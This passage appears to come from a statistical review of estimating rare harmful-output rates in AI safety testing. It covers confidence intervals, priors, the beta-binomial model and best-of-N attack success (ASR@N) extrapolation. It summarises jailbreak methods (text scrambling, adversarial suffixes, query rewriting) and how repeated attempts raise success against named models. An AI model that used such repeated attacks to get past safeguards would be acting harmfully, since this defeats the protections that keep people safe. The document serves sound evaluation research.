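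They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, both of which had coverage close to the nominal level even in small samples. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too conservative.

The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points understates the problem for low rates because it is an average over all possible rates, and only about one in a hundred of the simulated rates was below 1%. For a risk rate of exactly 1% and 100 trials, the binomial formula gives coverage of 63% for the normal interval, 92% for Wilson and 98% for Clopper-Pearson. Nearly all the normal interval's misses occur in runs with no successes.

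The normal interval covers the true rate less often when the behaviour is rarer. McGrath and Burke calculate its coverage for about 600 trials, the number that a conventional formula recommends for a margin of error of four percentage points. Coverage is 93.1% if the true rate is 1%, 45.2% if it is 0.1% and 5.8% if it is 0.01%.

However, they also argue that the choice of interval matters less than these figures suggest. If a team accepts only intervals with a relative margin of 0.5 or less, it needs about 1,600 trials at a rate of 1%, and with that many trials the normal, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals perform similarly. The argument is sound for a team that can run enough trials to expect about 16 successes. But their standard would reject every interval in the table for 100 trials, even though the upper limits of those intervals can rule out rates that a developer considers too high.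 A team that has to report a result from so few trials still has to choose its interval carefully.

### What the prior adds to a clean run

A Bayesian analysis combines the likelihood with a prior distribution over possible rates. Analysts often choose a Beta(a, b) prior because the arithmetic is simple. After k successes in n trials, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so a and b act like successes and failures seen earlier. Its mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n).

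The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally likely. Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. Beta(0.01, 1) represents a strong expectation that the behaviour is extremely rare or absent, with an 87% probability that the rate is below one in a million. These three priors lead to very different conclusions after 100 trials in which the behaviour never occurs.

| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound | Probability of a rate above 3%, before the trials | The same probability, after the trials |
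|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.98% | 2.9% | 97% | 4.6% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.50% | 1.9% | 89% | 1.3% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 0.01% | 0.003% | 3.4% | 0.01% |

The posterior means differ by a factor of about 100, even though the trials are the same. The upper bound can also depend strongly on the prior. The first two bounds are close, but the bound under Beta(0.01, 1) is nearly 900 times lower than under the uniform prior. That bound is below the posterior mean for the same prior, because most of the probability lies very close to zero and a small probability of higher rates raises the mean.

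The choice of prior would hardly matter if successes were common. With 20 successes in 100 trials, the three posterior means would be 20.6%, 20.3% and 19.8%.

Whatever the prior, a run with no successes is only 4.8% as probable at a rate of 3% as at a rate of zero. Below 0.1% the likelihood is nearly flat, so the posterior has nearly the same shape there as the prior. The trials are strong evidence against rates well above 3%, but the prior almost entirely determines how far below 3% the estimate falls.

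Software can report a lower limit above zero even when no trial succeeded. The uniform-prior method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives a 95% interval of 0.025% to 3.6% after 100 trials with no successes. That interval excludes a rate of one in a million, but 100 such trials can't rule out a rate that low. The lower limit comes entirely from the prior, so a developer should ignore it.

Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, had already disputed this reasoning for cases where no events are observed. Symmetrical priors such as Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is unreasonable for most rare events, and different supposedly neutral priors give different answers. The three authors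 prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-rays caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused 15 per 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's rate. A prior centred on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate is below five times that, gives a bound of 0.11%.

They also show that a cautious bound can stop being cautious when it is used in a later calculation. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule of three as a cautious estimate of the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. Using the posterior mean from a prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%. The high estimate of false alarms made a real illness look less likely, and a red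 team could make the same mistake when estimating how often its judge raises false alarms.

For AI models, the obvious source of prior knowledge is a related model. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) suggest using results from an older version to evaluate a newer one, or from a base model to evaluate its fine-tuned descendant. Their method counts the old results as extra trials of the new model. If 900 trials of the old model and 100 of the new one produce no successes, including the old trials lowers the upper bound from 2.9% to 0.3%, but nine tenths of the evidence then comes from the old model. Hariri and colleagues demonstrated the benefit of such priors on simulated models whose rates they knew. Fine-tuning can weaken a real model's refusals, in which case the old trials would make the new model look safer than it is.

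### How far a clean result should shift belief

A developer can avoid specifying a whole prior distribution by comparing two candidate rates, one unacceptable and one acceptable. Kaur takes this approach in order to calculate what a clean result is worth. If the unacceptable rate is p and the acceptable rate is a fraction r of it, the likelihood ratio of a clean run is

Λ = ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^n

The posterior odds of the unacceptable rate are its prior odds multiplied by Λ. Kaur sets r to 0.5 throughout, because safety reports commonly claim to have halved a rate. With 520 prompts and candidate rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. A developer who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%.

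Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the largest shift in belief that a single result can produce within a given testing budget. A clean run reaches this ceiling for evidence of safety, and rescoring or regrouping the same outputs cannot raise it. Setting Λ to a required value τ and solving for n gives approximately −ln τ/(p(1 − r)) trials. The exact numbers for r = 0.5 are as follows.

| Shift in the odds towards the acceptable rate | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
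|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The required shift in the odds depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates start out equally probable, the developer should require a hundredfold shift before release.

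Kaur uses these figures to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to shift the odds tenfold when p is 1%. For rarer harms, if 100,000 trials is the most anyone can run, a clean result cannot shift the odds even twofold once p is below about 0.0014%. That limit is an assumption, and a team with automated prompts and an automated judge might exceed it. Kaur also acknowledges that cleverer ways of eliciting harm could need fewer trials than the formula implies. One candidate is importance sampling, which deliberately oversamples rare outputs.

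### A clean run against a single failure

The same method shows what one harmful output is worth. Its likelihood ratio is 1/r, or 2, multiplied by the ratio for the remaining n − 1 clean trials. With 520 prompts and p at 0.01%, a single success nearly doubles the odds of the unacceptable rate, while a clean run lowers them by less than 3%. As p rises, a clean run becomes more surprising and so carries more weight. The two results carry equal weight at a crossing point of approximately

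p = ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r))

This is 0.13% for 520 prompts. Above that rate, Kaur concludes, a clean sheet is stronger evidence than a single failure.

This is correct, but it is easy to misread as a claim that a clean run outweighs a single success that favours the unacceptable rate, which is true only between 0.13% and 0.27%. Above 0.27%, a single success is also evidence for the acceptable rate. When the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the team should expect 5.2 and 2.6 successes respectively, so seeing only one shifts the odds about sevenfold towards 0.5%, and seeing none shifts them about fourteenfold.

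Comparing the safety of two models takes more data than estimating one model's risk rate. Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons at each of several sample sizes to estimate the *power* of eight test suites, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. If one model has a risk rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, the power is 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts), 22.6% for AdvBench and 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 questions). The other four suites fall within that range, so none of the eight reaches the conventional target of 80%, which would take about 3,679 prompts per model. When the higher rate is 8%, half of the suites have adequate power.

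In this calculation the suites differ only in their number of prompts, and the risk rates are assumed, so the percentages reflect sample size and little about the suites themselves. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and measure how often a model refuses without good reason, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

### Hypotheses a factor of two apart

Kaur's sample sizes come from comparing an unacceptable rate with one half as large. Although this comparison makes sense for checking whether a patch has halved a rate, it is an odd choice for deciding whether a model is safe, because a developer who would refuse to release a model at a rate of 1% would seldom accept 0.5%.

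The choice has a large effect on everything except the number of clean trials needed for a tenfold shift, which changes little. The figures below are for an unacceptable rate of 1%.

| Acceptable rate | Clean trials for a tenfold shift | Chance that a model at the acceptable rate has a clean run | Most that one success can multiply the odds of the unacceptable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 458 | 10% | 2 |
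| 0.1% | 255 | 77% | 10 |
| 0.001% | 230 | 99.8% | 1,000 |

Moving the acceptable rate from 0.5% to 0.001% only halves the number of trials, so Kaur's conclusion about rare harms still holds. Whatever acceptable rate is chosen, a tenfold shift requires at least about 2.3/p trials, which is 23,000 when p is 0.01%. The crossing point is more sensitive to the acceptable rate. With 520 prompts, it rises from 0.13% to 0.66% when the acceptable rate is a thousandth of the unacceptable one, so a single failure is stronger evidence than no failures over a much wider range.

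Requiring zero successes in 458 trials is a problem in practice, because a model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would meet that requirement only 10% of the time (first row). To distinguish 1% from 0.5% reliably, a team has to tolerate some successes and run more trials. With 3,000 trials, up to 18 successes still shift the odds at least tenfold towards 0.5%, and an acceptable model would stay within that limit 82% of the time.

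These calculations assume that the attack method would work on a dangerous model and that the trials are independent. If a team's 100 trials were ten rewordings of each of ten prompts, and the rewordings of a prompt succeeded or failed together, the team would have only ten independent trials. With no successes, its 95% upper bound would then be 26% instead of 3%.

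## Rates that differ from prompt to prompt

The binomial formula applies only when every trial has the same chance of success. A team can arrange this by drawing a new prompt at random for each trial, since the chance is then the average over the pool. But if it sends the same prompt several times, the chance on each of those trials is that prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the prompt produces the behaviour in a single sampled output. This can be far from the pool's average.

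### Many prompts rarely work and a few often do

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent each safety-related prompt three times to each of four AI models, at a setting that makes outputs nearly repeatable. On average, 14.4% of responses failed, counting incoherent answers as failures. Of the prompt–model pairs, 81.7% had no failures in three responses, while several prompts failed all three times. If every prompt had failed at the average rate, only 63% of the pairs would have had no failures. Giving each AI model its own average rate raises that figure only to about 65%.

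*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, with 20 responses to each prompt at various settings, and found a similar split. Most prompts drew consistent refusals. Between 18% and 28%, depending on the model, drew responses that the judge put in different categories (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same label, whereas at least 16 did for all 15 prompts about self-harm. Some of the variation came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical responses.

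Twenty responses are too few to detect rates much below 5%. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries, without a jailbreak. They compared these with a single response built by choosing the most probable word at each step.

| AI model | Queries with a harmful single response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
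| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single rate shared by all queries cannot easily explain both columns. For Phi-4, a rate of about one in 32,000 would account for the 27.1%. At that rate, even one harmful response in the first attempts at the 313 queries would be very unlikely, but there were three. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different sampling settings.

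Whether this variation matters depends on how people use the AI model. If each use involves a new random prompt from the pool, the expected number of harmful outputs depends only on the average rate. But an attacker who wants the answer to one particular request will repeat it. The relevant quantity is then the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of prompts that yield at least one success in N attempts.

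### The beta-binomial model

A few attempts per prompt cannot measure each prompt's rate precisely, but they can help describe how the rates vary across the pool. The *beta-binomial model* assumes that each prompt's rate p comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). This distribution describes real differences between prompts, not uncertainty about one rate as a Beta prior does. When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, which suits a pool where many prompts almost never work.

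Averaging the binomial formula over this distribution gives the probability of k successes in m attempts on one prompt:

P(k successes) = C(m, k) × B(α + k, β + m − k) / B(α, β)

Here B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions (for a positive whole number n, Γ(n) = (n − 1)!). The likelihood of a test is the product of these probabilities over all its prompts.

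Two combinations of α and β are easier to interpret than the parameters themselves:

μ = α/(α + β) and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

The parameter μ is the average rate, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts on the same prompt. The correlation approaches 0 when all prompts have nearly the same rate and 1 when each prompt works either almost always or almost never.

### From the two parameters to ASR@N

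A prompt with rate p resists N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the Beta density by (1 − p)^N simply replaces β with β + N, so the average over the pool is B(α, β + N)/B(α, β). Subtracting it from 1 gives

ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]

The arguments of the two gamma functions in the last bracket differ by α, and for large N their ratio is close to N^(−α). Therefore

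ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive both formulas in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They find the approximation accurate to about 1% for 20 or more attempts if α is below 1 and β is below 2. Rare behaviour tends to imply a much larger β, which makes the approximation less accurate. For Beta(1, 99), which has an average rate of 1%, the approximation gives an ASR@100 of 1%, but the exact value is 50.3%. For small N, they suggest replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which corrects the error in this example.

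The following pools all have an average rate of 1%.

| Distribution of rates | ρ | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every prompt | 0 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.01 | 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.09 | 1% | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.5 | 1% | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% |

A larger α makes ASR@N approach 100% faster, because the share of prompts with no successful attack after N attempts shrinks as N^(−α). Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but their formulas and results contradict it.

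Since α is an exponent, an error in estimating it matters more as N grows. Suppose the true distribution is Beta(0.1, 9.9) and a team gets the average right but estimates α as 0.2. For ten attempts, the team predicts 8.0% instead of 7.0%, which hardly matters, but for 1,000 attempts it predicts 55% instead of 37%.

### One attempt per prompt reveals only the average

Suppose a team tries each of K prompts once. Setting m = 1 in the beta-binomial formula gives a success probability of α/(α + β), which is μ. If k prompts succeed, the likelihood, leaving out constants, is

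L(α, β) = μ^k × (1 − μ)^(K − k)

This is the ordinary binomial likelihood, and ρ does not appear in it. Every pair of α and β with the same ratio gives the same distribution of data, so the two parameters are structurally unidentifiable. A million prompts would determine μ almost exactly, but the profile likelihood of ρ would still be flat.

All four pools in the table would produce the same results in a test with one attempt per prompt, yet their ASR@1,000 ranges from 7% to nearly 100%. A pool in which 1% of prompts always worked and the rest never did would also produce those results, but its ASR@1,000 would be 1%. A benchmark that sends each prompt once can therefore measure the average rate well, but it cannot show how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

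### Two attempts are enough in principle

With two attempts per prompt, the probability that both succeed is the average of p², which equals the squared mean plus the variance. The variance of the Beta distribution is ρμ(1 − μ), so

P(both succeed) = μ² + ρμ(1 − μ)

Unlimited prompts would reveal both this probability and μ. The equation would then give ρ, and the definitions of μ and ρ would give α and β. Therefore, α and β are structurally identifiable if each prompt gets at least two attempts.

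However, the equation shows that information about ρ comes from repeated successes, which are scarce when the behaviour is rare. If a team tries each of 100 prompts twice, the expected number of prompts that succeed twice is 0.01 for the first pool in the table, 0.02 for the second, 0.1 for the third and 0.5 for the fourth. Even with the fourth pool, the team would have a 60% chance of seeing no prompt succeed twice.

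Suppose the 200 trials produce two successes, on different prompts. The best fit is the first pool, in which every prompt has a rate of 1%. But the log-likelihood of the fourth pool is only 0.89 lower, within the cut-off of 1.92, so the data are consistent with both an ASR@1,000 of 7% and one of nearly 100%. If both successes had come from the same prompt, the best fit would have been a pool in which 1% of prompts always work and the others never do, which gives an ASR@1,000 of 1%. The estimated average rate is 1% in both cases, so the difference in predicted ASR@1,000 comes entirely from which prompt produced the second success.

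More trials eventually solve the problem, but the number required rises steeply as the behaviour gets rarer. In the third pool, one prompt in 1,000 succeeds on both of two attempts, so a team needs 10,000 prompts to expect ten repeated successes. If the average rate fell to 0.1% while α stayed at 0.1, the team would need about 918,000 prompts, about 92 times as many. Estimating the average rate with the same relative precision as before would take only about ten times as many trials.

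### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested the beta-binomial model on real attacks, using a method they call SABER. They took 159 harmful queries from the standard HarmBench collection and combined three attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges into 12 set-ups. One attack scrambles and recapitalises the text at random, another uses a trained model to add adversarial suffixes, and the third uses a reasoning model to rewrite the query. Each attempt sampled the attack afresh, so a query's rate is an average over many adversarial versions of it.

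For each set-up, they ran 10,000 attempts per query to establish the true ASR@1,000. They then predicted ASR@1,000 using only 100 of those attempts per query. Over five repetitions, SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive method.

The naive method takes each query's observed success rate, k/100, calculates 1 − (1 − k/100)^1000 and averages the results. Its main weakness is that it gives any query with no observed successes a zero chance of ever succeeding. A query with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but it would almost certainly produce at least one in 1,000.

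*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses simulations to show that this kind of calculation is biased even when the team predicts the outcome of fewer attempts than it has made. The paper instead uses an unbiased estimator, 1 − C(n − c, N)/C(n, N), where c is the number of successes in n attempts. This is the chance that a random selection of N of the n attempts includes a success, so it only works when N is no larger than n.

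SABER's most accurate version does not rely on the fitted distribution alone. It starts from the observed share of queries that resisted all n attempts and uses the fitted α only to calculate how that share shrinks:

Predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

This makes the prediction less sensitive to α. When a team extrapolates from 100 attempts to 1,000, an error of 0.1 in α changes the predicted resisting share by a factor of about 1.26. If the team used N^(−α) with a fixed constant, the same error would change the predicted share by a factor of two.

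The results also show why the average rate poorly predicts the success of repeated attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, scored by HarmBench's own judge, the fitted average rate is 27% for the suffix attack and 15% for text scrambling. But the fitted α is 0.16 for the suffix attack and 0.37 for scrambling, and scrambling overtakes the suffix attack by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, scrambling has succeeded on 93% of queries and the suffix attack on 75%.

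SABER's error averaged 0.8 points in the six set-ups where the true ASR@1,000 exceeded 97%, and 2.5 points in the other six. The largest error was 6.05 points. SABER tended to understate the danger, predicting too low a rate in nine of the twelve set-ups. It was still more accurate than the naive method in every set-up except one, where both correctly predicted 100%.

### Why the fits were stable

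Feng and colleagues conclude from a simulation that accurate fits do not require many attempts per query. The simulation used 159 queries and true values of α = 0.4 and β = 4. The estimates were much better with ten attempts per query than with five, and almost as good with 50 as with 1,000.

The average rate in this simulation is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. Five attempts per query make 795 trials, which yield 72 successes on average. About 18 queries succeed at least twice, and these repeated successes make the fit stable. If α stayed at 0.4 but the average rate were 0.1%, the same 795 trials would yield 0.8 successes on average, and only about one test in 180 would contain a query that succeeded twice.

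The real attacks also succeeded often. The fitted parameters imply average success rates between 3% and 68%, so even the least effective set-up would produce about 500 successes in 15,900 attempts. These experiments are good evidence that the beta-binomial model can extrapolate tenfold when successes are plentiful, but they do not test whether it works for a behaviour that appears a few times in several hundred trials.

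A team with so few successes should not rely on SABER's standard confidence interval either. The interval is calculated from the Fisher information for α, and Feng and colleagues found that their standard error formula did not match simulations with few queries. Like all curvature-based intervals, it can also be finite when the likelihood sets no limit.

### What the Beta distribution has to supply

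The argument that two attempts are enough assumes that the rates follow a Beta distribution. Without that assumption, even unlimited prompts with m attempts each determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^m. ASR@N depends on the averages of powers up to p^N, so if N is larger than m, two pools can produce the same distribution of test results but have different values of ASR@N. Extrapolating beyond the tested number of attempts always requires an assumption about the distribution's shape.

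The most important part of that shape is near zero, where a small test provides almost no information. Under any Beta distribution, every prompt has a rate above zero, so ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some queries may be unbreakable, for example because a filter always blocks them. Their extension gives a share π of queries a rate of exactly zero, which limits ASR@N to 1 − π. But 100 attempts can hardly distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in 100,000. At the latter rate, all 100 attempts would fail 99.9% of the time, but a million attempts would almost certainly include a success.

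Feng and colleagues checked how well the Beta distribution fitted their data. Nine of the 12 set-ups passed, one was marginal and two failed, apparently because too many queries had rates near 0 or 100%. SABER's predictions for the two that failed were still accurate, with errors of 0.50 and 2.29 points. Passing the check only weakly supports predictions about rates too low to show up in the test.

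*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) also found that the beta-binomial model predicts well. They used it to forecast success within up to 1,000 attempts on harmful requests, mathematics problems and programming tasks, and checked the forecasts against 10,000 samples per problem. The model's forecasts were more accurate than those of two older methods.

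One older method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate against the logarithm of the number of attempts, and it sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues point out that it treats the rates at different numbers of attempts as independent, although they come from the same samples, and that a power law may hold only for large numbers of attempts. The other method sorts the observed rates into bins before fitting a Beta distribution, and it consistently underestimated the success rate at large numbers of attempts.

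The comparison does not isolate the benefit of the beta-binomial model, because Kazdan and colleagues also gave more attempts to the harder problems. They prove that their prediction converges as the number of attempts on a fixed set of problems grows, but note that the limit can be wrong if the Beta distribution does not match the true rates. They could not check success rates below about one in 10,000.

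### Repeated attempts are worth less than new prompts

Variation between prompts also affects estimates of the average rate. Attempts on the same prompt have correlation ρ, so if a team makes m attempts on each of K prompts, the variance of the overall success rate is

μ(1 − μ)/(Km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate the average equally well. Kaur calculates that with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for ten attempts per prompt and 3.4 for 25, so with 25 attempts the effective sample size is 71% smaller than the number of trials. The effective sample size cannot exceed K/ρ, however many attempts a team makes on each prompt. For 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, that limit is 1,000.

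The correlations in real attacks can be much higher. The parameters that Feng and colleagues fitted imply values of ρ between 0.06 and 0.63. Their 15,900 attempts per set-up gave as much information about the average rate as between about 250 and 2,400 independent trials would.

When no trial succeeds, the team cannot estimate ρ from its own results, although the upper bound depends on ρ. In the earlier example, with no successes in ten rewordings of each of ten prompts, the upper bound is 3% if ρ = 0 and 26% if ρ = 1. If ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 53, for which the binomial formula gives an upper bound of 5.5%. The beta-binomial model gives 4.2%. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly because the design effect corrects a variance and does not turn correlated trials into a smaller binomial sample.

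Broadwater reports that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt, but the number needed depends on how common the failures are. At a rate of 1%, 50 responses to a prompt contain half a failure on average. The average of single responses is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate if the prompts and settings are the same, although Broadwater argues that shallow testing systematically underestimates it. The share of prompts with at least one failure does necessarily grow as a team samples more responses. The longer version of the study, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, reports that the average failure rate was already above zero with one response per prompt, and says only that shallow testing may mischaracterise the risk.

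### When a report counts only prompts

Collecting several responses per prompt does not help outsiders if the published count records only whether any of them was harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a success rate of 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the evaluator, for 50 unchanged requests with 100 responses each. The paper points out that this best-of-100 figure does not estimate the probability that a single response is harmful. If the 50% figure is taken at face value, the average rate per response could be 0.69%, with all requests equally likely to succeed, or 50%, with half of them always succeeding and the rest never doing so.

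The Claude 2 disclosure, with four flagged prompts out of 328 and five responses to each, has the same limitation. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the published count gives an ASR@5 estimate of 1.2%. Each prompt contributes one yes-or-no result, so the likelihood depends on α and β only through ASR@5, and the two parameters are structurally unidentifiable, as in single-attempt tests.

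The four prompts could have produced between four and 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, so the observed per-response rate is between 0.24% and 1.2%. Kaur notes that the model card describes one flagged case in which about half of the sampled responses were affected, but the total number of harmful responses across the four prompts is still unknown.

The uncertainty is much greater for a persistent attacker. An ASR@5 of 1.2% is compatible with an ASR@1,000 of 91% if every prompt has the same rate, or 1.2% if four prompts always work and the other 324 never do. Publishing the number of harmful responses to each prompt would have let outsiders calculate the per-response rate and begin to distinguish these cases without more trials.

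## Diagnosing an unstable fit with the profile likelihood

The success counts for each prompt are not always enough to determine how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Suppose a team draws 20 prompts at random from a pool, tries each one five times, and sees three successes in total. In data set A, three different prompts succeed once each. In data set B, one prompt succeeds three times and the other 19 never do. The pooled success rate is 3% in both. The team wants to know ASR@1000, the share of prompts in the pool that would yield at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

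The beta-binomial likelihood is simple for counts this small. Let S be the sum of ln(1 + α/(β + j)) for j from 0 to 4, so that e^(−S) is the probability that a prompt resists all five attempts. Leaving out constants, the log-likelihoods are

A: 3 ln[α/(β + 4)] − 20S

B: ln[α(α + 1)(α + 2)] − ln[(β + 2)(β + 3)(β + 4)] − 20S

### The same three successes, arranged differently

For A, the log-likelihood keeps rising as α and β grow while α/(α + β) stays near 3%. The best fit is therefore the limit in which every prompt has a rate of exactly 3%, so the estimated ASR@1000 is indistinguishable from 100%. For B, the best fit is α = 0.020 and β = 0.79, which gives an ASR@1000 of 14%. If one prompt had succeeded twice and another once, the estimate would have been 50%.

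All three results can easily come from the same pool. Take α = 0.1 and β = 3.6, for which the true ASR@1000 is 44%. Among tests of this pool that end with exactly three successes, 31% look like A, 16% look like B, and 53% have the two-and-one pattern. Depending on luck, the team would report 100%, 14% or 50%, even though the beta-binomial model is correct and the program has found the best fit in every case.

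The pair α = 0.1 and β = 3.6 also fits both data sets acceptably. Its log-likelihood is below the maximum by 1.41 for A and 0.83 for B, both within the usual cut-off of 1.92. A team that looked only at the best fits would miss this.

### Profiling ASR@1000 step by step

The profile likelihood shows how well each value of a parameter fits the data when the other parameters are adjusted to give the best fit.

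1. Choose the quantity that matters for the decision. Here it is ASR@1000, which the beta-binomial formula gives for any α and β.
2. Choose a grid of values for that quantity, and hold it at the first one, say 5%.
3. Refit the rest. Many pairs of α and β give an ASR@1000 of exactly 5%. For each β, solve the formula for α and calculate the log-likelihood, then keep the best pair.
4. Record how far that log-likelihood is below the overall maximum. Repeat for the other grid values and plot the gaps.
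5. Compare the curve with the threshold. The values with a gap of at most 1.92 form the 95% interval.
6. Look at how the refitted parameters change along the part of the curve that stays below the threshold.

Five grid values are enough to show the shape of both curves.

| ASR@1000 held at | Gap for A | Refitted α and β for A | Gap for B | Refitted α and β for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.59 | 0.0074 and 1.4 | 0.37 | 0.0057 and 0.48 |
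| 20% | 3.00 | 0.035 and 2.1 | 0.05 | 0.030 and 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.17 | 0.13 and 5.2 | 0.98 | 0.12 and 3.0 |
| 80% | 0.47 | 0.37 and 13 | 2.30 | 0.34 and 8.8 |
| 99% | 0.12 | 1.5 and 51 | 3.98 | 1.4 and 40 |

On a finer grid, the gap for A falls below 1.92 at 33% and stays below it, so the interval runs from 33% to 100%. The interval for B runs from 0.75% to 72%. Its lower limit can be this low even though one of the 20 tested prompts certainly works, because the interval describes the pool, and a team can draw an unusually weak prompt by chance.

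The two intervals overlap between 33% and 72%, although the best estimates are 100% and 14%. B rules out a pool of identical prompts, because a result like it would occur in about one test in 3,600 if every prompt had a rate of 3%. A rules out few levels of variation, because a pool with moderate differences between prompts would also often produce three single successes.

Whether the intervals are narrow enough depends on the decision. A developer who would withhold any model with an ASR@1000 above 20% could decide from A, because its whole interval is above 20%. The same developer could not decide from B, because its interval includes values both above and below 20%.

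### What moves along the flat stretch

The sixth step helps explain why an interval is wide. Raue and colleagues follow the refitted parameters along a profile to find which ones compensate for one another. In this example, α and β rise together, but the average rate and the correlation between attempts on the same prompt show more clearly what is happening.

Across the interval for A, from 33% to 100%, the average rate rises only from 2.1% to 3%, while the correlation falls from 0.23 to zero. The uncertainty for A therefore comes mainly from not knowing how much the prompts differ. Across the interval for B, the average rate rises from 0.2% to 3.8% and the correlation falls from 0.73 to 0.13, so both contribute substantially to the uncertainty. More single attempts on new prompts would narrow the range of plausible average rates, which would help with B much more than with A.

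If a model has only two parameters, an analyst can also plot the likelihood for every pair of values. SciML's *Practical Identifiability Analysis using LikelihoodProfiler.jl*, a guide to open-source profiling software, does this for a population growth model fitted to two simulated data sets, one good and one poor. The good data give a single clear optimum, while the poor data give a long, banana-shaped region of parameter pairs that fit about equally well. Such a plot is impractical for a model with many parameters, but the profile for each parameter is still a single curve.

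### The prediction profile likelihood

The standard profile fixes a parameter of the model, such as α. ASR@1000 is not a parameter but a prediction that depends on both α and β. Kreutz, Raue and Timmer (2012), in *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models*, extend the method to this case with what they call the *prediction profile likelihood*. If F(θ) is the prediction that the model makes when its parameters equal θ, then

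PPL(z) = max of log L(θ) over all θ for which F(θ) = z

The interval consists of every z for which PPL(z) is within 1.92 of the maximum log-likelihood. Steps 2 to 5 calculate this interval with F(θ) equal to ASR@1000. The method works for any quantity an analyst can compute from the model, including ratios and totals.

Profiling α alone would be a poor substitute. For A, the 95% interval for α runs from about 0.07 to infinity, so α is practically non-identifiable. But most of that range makes little difference to the prediction, because ASR@1000 stays above 99% once α exceeds 1.5 and β is refitted. An interval for α also doesn't translate directly into an interval for ASR@1000, because β changes as well. The method of Kreutz and colleagues avoids this translation and does not require the individual parameters to be identifiable.

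Their simplest example is a chemical reaction in which a starting compound turns into an intermediate and then into a product. They simulated 11 noisy measurements of the product and used them to predict the amount of the starting compound. The prediction had a finite interval when the measurements continued until the product levelled off, but the interval had no upper limit when all 11 came from the early phase, while the product was still increasing. Since the number of measurements was the same, the difference came from their timing. Red-team data can have the same weakness if a team runs its trials under conditions that do little to constrain the prediction it needs.

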